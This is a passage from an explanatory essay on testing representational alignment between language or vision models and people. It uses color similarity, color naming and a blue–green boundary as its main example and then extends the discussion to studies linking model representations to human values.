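| shared information | the model can work out which colors people find alike | yes | strong for GPT-4 |
| shared function | it answers as people do for new colors, kinds of input and tasks | yes, as far as the tests go | fairly strong for similarity, weaker for names |
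| shared geometry | distances between its activations match human similarities | no, this takes internal measurements | weak in small text-only models, stronger in some networks trained on images |
| geometry in use | its answers depend on those distances | no, this takes changes to the activations | limited to a few colors in vision-language models |
| shared mechanism | it gets from a color to an answer by the same steps as people | no | none |

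Shared information is the safest claim. For the older GPT models it is also a claim about text, which is all they learned from.

Whether a model appears to treat colors as people do depends on which tasks it is tested on. GPT-4 did well at judging how similar colors are, but it overused "turquoise" when naming them. If a person gave the same similarity ratings as everyone else but called dozens of green and blue chips turquoise, they would seem to have normal vision and an odd vocabulary. With a model, it is harder to know which task better reflects what it has learned.

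A layer can have human-like distances between colors that later layers don't use, and a model can answer as people do without having such distances at any one layer. Savietto and colleagues' steering experiments are the best evidence that models use their color geometry, but they tested only distinct colors, such as red and blue. The color vectors also outperformed HSV distance mainly at predicting the models' confidence, not their choices.

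The claim that language models and humans share a mechanism is the hardest to support, because quite different processes can produce the same pattern of answers, as with the apparent color categories of Garside and colleagues' macaques. Human color vision also begins with signals from three types of cone, while a text-only model begins with pieces of a word or a hex code, so any shared steps would have to come later.

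## How should representational alignment be tested, for color and beyond?

Researchers can test representational alignment by stating a specific claim about a model, deciding in advance which results would refute it, and checking the model's answers, its activations and the link between them. A single similarity score isn't enough, because the same model can score high on one task, measure or kind of input and low on another.

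Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, also want to know whether a model's concepts of harm or honesty match ours in cases nobody has tested. A model that labels a thousand lies correctly might have learned the concept "false statement" instead of "dishonesty". It would then miss a true statement chosen to mislead.

Such tests are easier to develop for color because human reference data already exist and new test colors take almost no effort to make.

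In their survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) separate three aims: measuring how well two systems' representations agree, mapping them into a shared space, and making them more alike. They also say that a study has to specify the test items, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, how those measurements become comparable vectors, and the formula that scores the match. Changing any of these can change the result.

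### Comparing a model with people and with chance

Researchers can use the agreement among people as a ceiling on the agreement they expect from a model, but this human ceiling depends on whether they compare group averages or individuals. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people arrange 100 photographs by similarity and, separately, 100 captions describing them. The average photograph and caption arrangements correlated at 0.781, but the correlation was only 0.161 when the researchers compared individuals' arrangements. A model that scored 0.5 would therefore be well below the group ceiling but far above the individual one.

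Trivial baselines show how much of a score requires no human-like processing at all. One such baseline is luck. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 vision models four tasks that depend on how people group what they see. In one task, the models and ten people identified 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 kinds of object. To find out whether a model failed on the same silhouettes as people, the researchers calculated

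κ = (c − c_chance) / (1 − c_chance)

where c is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong. The correction has the same form as the one in the adjusted Rand index, and it makes a large difference. People were right about 72% of the time, and two observers with that accuracy would agree in this sense on 60% of the silhouettes even if their errors were unrelated.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the average κ between two people, 0.489. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model makes human-like errors. The paper's title still overstates the results. Accuracy and κ had a weak positive correlation (0.38), so more accurate models tended to make slightly more human-like errors. The human figure of 0.489 is also an average, and individual people scored between 0.31 and 0.62 when compared with the other nine.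 The other 30 models that were more accurate than people had a median κ of about 0.38, which is within that range.

The ranking of models also changed with the task. When the models had to pick the odd one out of three colors, DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, matched the human choice 70% of the time and CLIP 51%. With photographs of objects, CLIP did better, matching 50% of the time to DINOv2's 43%. Several small open vision-language models scored about 35% on colors, which is what a model would score by always choosing the same position.

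### Changing the input and the test items

Testing with several input formats reveals when a result depends on the format. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on memory tasks, such as judging whether two objects seen at different times belonged to the same category. Some networks received photographs, while others received a symbolic code listing each object's category, identity, position, angle and size. The researchers then gave 12 of the tasks to people, with 20 participants per task, and correlated people's accuracy on each trial with the networks' accuracy.

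Averaged over five network designs, the networks given photographs had correlations with people about 0.2 higher than those of the networks given symbolic codes. The symbolic networks were originally much more accurate, so the researchers used versions from earlier in training to make accuracy similar. The researchers suggest that the symbolic code removed information about which objects look alike. It gave each object its own on-off input, so a car was as different from another car as from a pear, and nothing in that input would lead a network to confuse the pairs that people confuse.

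A hex code preserves some of that information. GPT-4's similarity ratings matched people's slightly better with hex codes than with images, so researchers can't assume that images will always produce more human-like ratings.

The choice of items matters as much as the format. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe neurons in BERT that seemed to respond to song titles in one dataset and to dates of historical events in another. They recommend testing on categories that researchers didn't use to develop the measure, which catches explanations that fit only the original items. They also recommend "controversial" items, for which competing explanations make different predictions. For a color boundary, these are mostly the colors near it, since almost any explanation predicts that grass green is "green".

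### Using several measures and every layer

A single measure can hide large differences between models. In the rock experiment from *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, the eight-dimensional maps of Qwen2.5-VL's and GPT-4o's ratings matched people's about equally well on average (0.76 and 0.75). But when the researchers used the maps to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types, GPT-4o's map explained 89.5% of the variance and Qwen's only 75.7%.

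The result also depended on a small choice in the analysis, the number of dimensions the map had before the researchers rotated it. GPT-4o's match on the red–green dimension was 0.80 with ten dimensions but only 0.32 with eight. The same ratings could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4o arranges reds and greens as people do.

GPT-4o's map predicted people's sorting better than a map built from people's similarity ratings, which explained 83.5%. The researchers think the model's ratings were less noisy, which is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. The gap nearly disappeared when they added five more features that people had rated and let each feature's importance vary (92.8% against 92.1%).

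Researchers can test a model's internal representations by combining a measure of the overall arrangement of colors, such as RSA, with one that checks whether each color has the right neighbors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the chance level for the neighbor measure is easy to calculate. If each of n items has k neighbors, two unrelated systems will share an average fraction of k/(n − 1) of each item's neighbors. For ten neighbors among 330 chips, that is about 3%, regardless of how many dimensions the vectors have.

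Reporting every layer's score helps readers see whether a good result came from picking the best of many layers. Suppose a model has 24 layers, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the actual chance is lower, but picking the best layer still inflates the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends shuffling the items many times, finding the best layer's score after each shuffle, and comparing the original best score with the shuffled ones.

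### Changing the representation

A model could pass all these checks without using the representation that researchers measured. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can intervene by changing part of the model and comparing the effect with a prediction.

Bai and colleagues kept the memory component of a network trained on symbols and retrained only its input and output connections on photographs. The resulting network's correlation with people was 0.446, almost the same as that of a network trained entirely on photographs (0.452). The reverse procedure reached only 0.138, barely more than a symbolic network with an untrained memory component (0.126). So the human-like errors came mainly from the input, and training the memory component on photographs was unnecessary. Comparing the original networks could not have shown this. However, the networks that received photographs also used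 vision encoders pretrained on large image collections, which may have contributed to the benefit.

### Does a model share the blue–green boundary?

The same checks apply to the claim that a vision-language model shares English speakers' boundary between green and blue. Suppose researchers make 21 patches of equal lightness and chroma, running from a clear green (step 1) to a clear blue (step 21). English speakers see one patch at a time and choose "green" or "blue". Offering only two names prevents a model's overuse of "turquoise" from hiding the boundary, but the test then can't detect that overuse.

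The share of "blue" answers at step x should roughly follow a curve:

P(blue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − b)/s))

Here b is the boundary, where people are evenly split, and s is how gradual the change is. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 10.5 and s is 1 for people, and that two large groups of speakers rarely differ in b by more than half a step. At step 12, 82% of people would say "blue". A model with a boundary of 12.5 and the same s would say it 38% of the time.

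That model would clearly misplace the boundary, yet its most frequent name for each patch would match people's on 19 of the 21 patches, or 90%. On the four patches nearest the human boundary, it would match on only two.

| Check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| human ceiling | the model's boundary is more than half a step from people's |
| trivial baseline | the model switches wherever the blue channel exceeds the green one, even in series where people switch elsewhere |
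| several input formats | the boundary is right for hex codes but not for images |
| items near the boundary | the model names clear greens and blues correctly but misnames patches close to step 10.5 |
| new categories | the boundary moves on cars or clothing, and people's does not |
| several measures | distances match people's overall, but blue-greens have the wrong neighbors |
| every layer | the best layer does no better than the best layer after shuffling |
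| intervention | pushing the activations toward blue doesn't move the boundary as predicted |

Failing any of the first five checks would refute the claim that the model names these colors as people do, at least for the inputs tested. The last three test a stronger claim, that the model has a human-like internal scale from green to blue and uses it to choose the name. If the model failed only those, it would still switch from "green" to "blue" where people do.

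For the intervention, researchers could find a direction from green to blue by subtracting the average activations for typical greens from those for typical blues. They would then measure how far the activations move in that direction from one patch to the next. Adding two steps' worth of movement should make every patch count as two steps bluer, so the boundary should shift from 10.5 to about 8.5. If the boundary stays at 10.5, the model doesn't use that direction to choose the name. If an equally large push in a random direction shifts the boundary as far, the edit is probably just disrupting the model. Turning red into blue, as in the earlier steering experiments, is a much easier test.

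A lack of evidence against the claim wouldn't be enough to support it. Even a best estimate of exactly 10.5 for the model's boundary would be inconclusive if it were uncertain by three steps either way. The claim applies only to languages that make this distinction. For Vietnamese, whose word *xanh* covers both colors, the right result would be no boundary.

No one appears to have run all eight checks on one model. Most color studies so far include two or three.

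### What representational alignment predicts

A high alignment score would be more useful if it predicted something else about a model. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) made the best-known attempt to link such scores to human values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and had people rate how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another.

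A simple learning program then repeatedly chose among actions and received the morality rating of each action it chose as a reward. It estimated an action's value from the rewards for similar actions, using a table of similarities from one of 20 language models. The table stayed fixed, so the researchers could test whether a more human-like one helped. After learning from 25 actions, the program chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

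More human-like tables led to better choices among the new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. The researchers repeated the test with nine other ratings:

| What people rated | Correlation between human-like similarity and reward on new actions |
|---|---|
| integrity | 0.61 |
| loyalty | 0.60 |
| social status | 0.55 |
| compassion | 0.53 |
| popularity | 0.45 |
| honesty | 0.41 |
| fairness | 0.35 |
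| enjoyability | 0.23 |
| difficulty | −0.24 |

The researchers suggest that difficulty is the exception because it depends on a person's own abilities. When they gradually moved the models' similarity tables toward the human one, every model performed better. Nothing else about the learning program changed, which makes it more likely that the similarity table was responsible.

The link was much weaker when nine chatbots chose the actions themselves, with a correlation of 0.10. They rarely chose immoral actions, which left little room for improvement. The main result therefore concerns a simple program that depends entirely on its similarity table, and it may have little bearing on a language model that already avoids actions such as stealing. For the GPT models, the "representations" were also similarity ratings, not activations.

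Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that found a U-shaped relationship between a model's alignment with humans and how well it learns from few examples. Models with very human-like or very un-human-like representations generalized well, while those in between did worse. More alignment is therefore not always better, at least for this kind of learning.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models whose representations were more like human brain activity also tended to generalize better. That could be because better training improves both. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) trained a small vision-language model to match dimensions derived from human behavior. Its representations became more similar to brain activity in all four people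 tested, at every depth examined. Experiments like this change alignment directly, so they could also test whether greater alignment causes better generalization.

Activations can also help predict how training will change a model's values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four open models to follow one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then measured how each copy's choices between two conflicting values changed, covering 66 values. The researchers cite evidence of a surprising side effect, that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

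They tried to predict these effects from how similar two values were before the training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values had a correlation of 0.45, out of an estimated maximum of 0.89. Comparing the text of example responses fell in between, so some of the improvement came from using examples instead of definitions. The study shows that internal measurements can add information about future behavior. But it compared models only with themselves, so it doesn't show that a model's values are related to one another as people's are.

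### From colors to values

The procedure applies to values better than the results do. A model with human-like color categories may have a concept of harm very different from people's. Model rankings correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62 even across Athreya and Malladi's four visual tasks, and harm has much less in common with color than silhouettes do.

Values are also harder to test than color. Researchers can use color coordinates to space 21 patches evenly across a boundary, but they have no comparable scale from honest to dishonest. They could make a true statement gradually more misleading, but each change might also alter its length, tone or likely consequences, and a model could be responding to any of these.

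The human reference is also harder to choose for values than for color. "Blue" is the right English name for a patch if most English speakers call it that, but most people in a survey could be wrong when they call an action harmless. People who disagree about a color's name mostly draw the boundary between neighboring colors in different places, while people who disagree about harm may have conflicting principles or interests. Averaging their ratings can produce a position that almost nobody holds. Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, with 20 people rating each value.

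*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of language-processing research, found that papers often don't make clear what they are aligning, with which concept, for which people, or how far the results should generalize. A study of the blue–green boundary would have the same problem if it claimed that a model "names colors correctly" without saying in which language.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a model meant to represent a population should reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related, as well as their average answers. Suppose half of a population supports two policies and the other half supports neither. A model that answered each question independently and at random would match both averages, but it would support both policies only 25% of the time instead of 50%.

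### Is behavior enough?

One objection is that only behavior matters, because a model harms people through what it does. On this view, if a model is honest in every situation, it makes no difference how it represents honesty. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves say that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching answers.

Internal tests are also unreliable. Similarity measures disagree with one another, and most give more weight to large differences between activations than to small ones. They would therefore mostly miss a signal that barely changes a model's activations, even if the model relies heavily on it. Someone who trusted these measures could reject a model that behaves well or, worse, approve one that behaves badly.

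This is a good reason not to treat an alignment score as a goal in itself. When behavior and an internal score disagree on a tested case, researchers should go by the behavior. But nobody can test every situation, and alignment researchers worry most about the untested ones. Behavioral tests are weak there too, because they are only informative if new cases resemble the tested ones.

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that internal measurements can improve predictions about new cases, though 0.45 is far from good enough to certify that a model is safe. Researchers could test this directly by predicting a model's answers to new cases from its past answers alone, then adding measurements of its activations. If the predictions don't improve, the internal test adds nothing, even if the representation looks human-like. Color would be an easy place to try this, because researchers can always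 make more patches near a boundary and check the predictions the same day.
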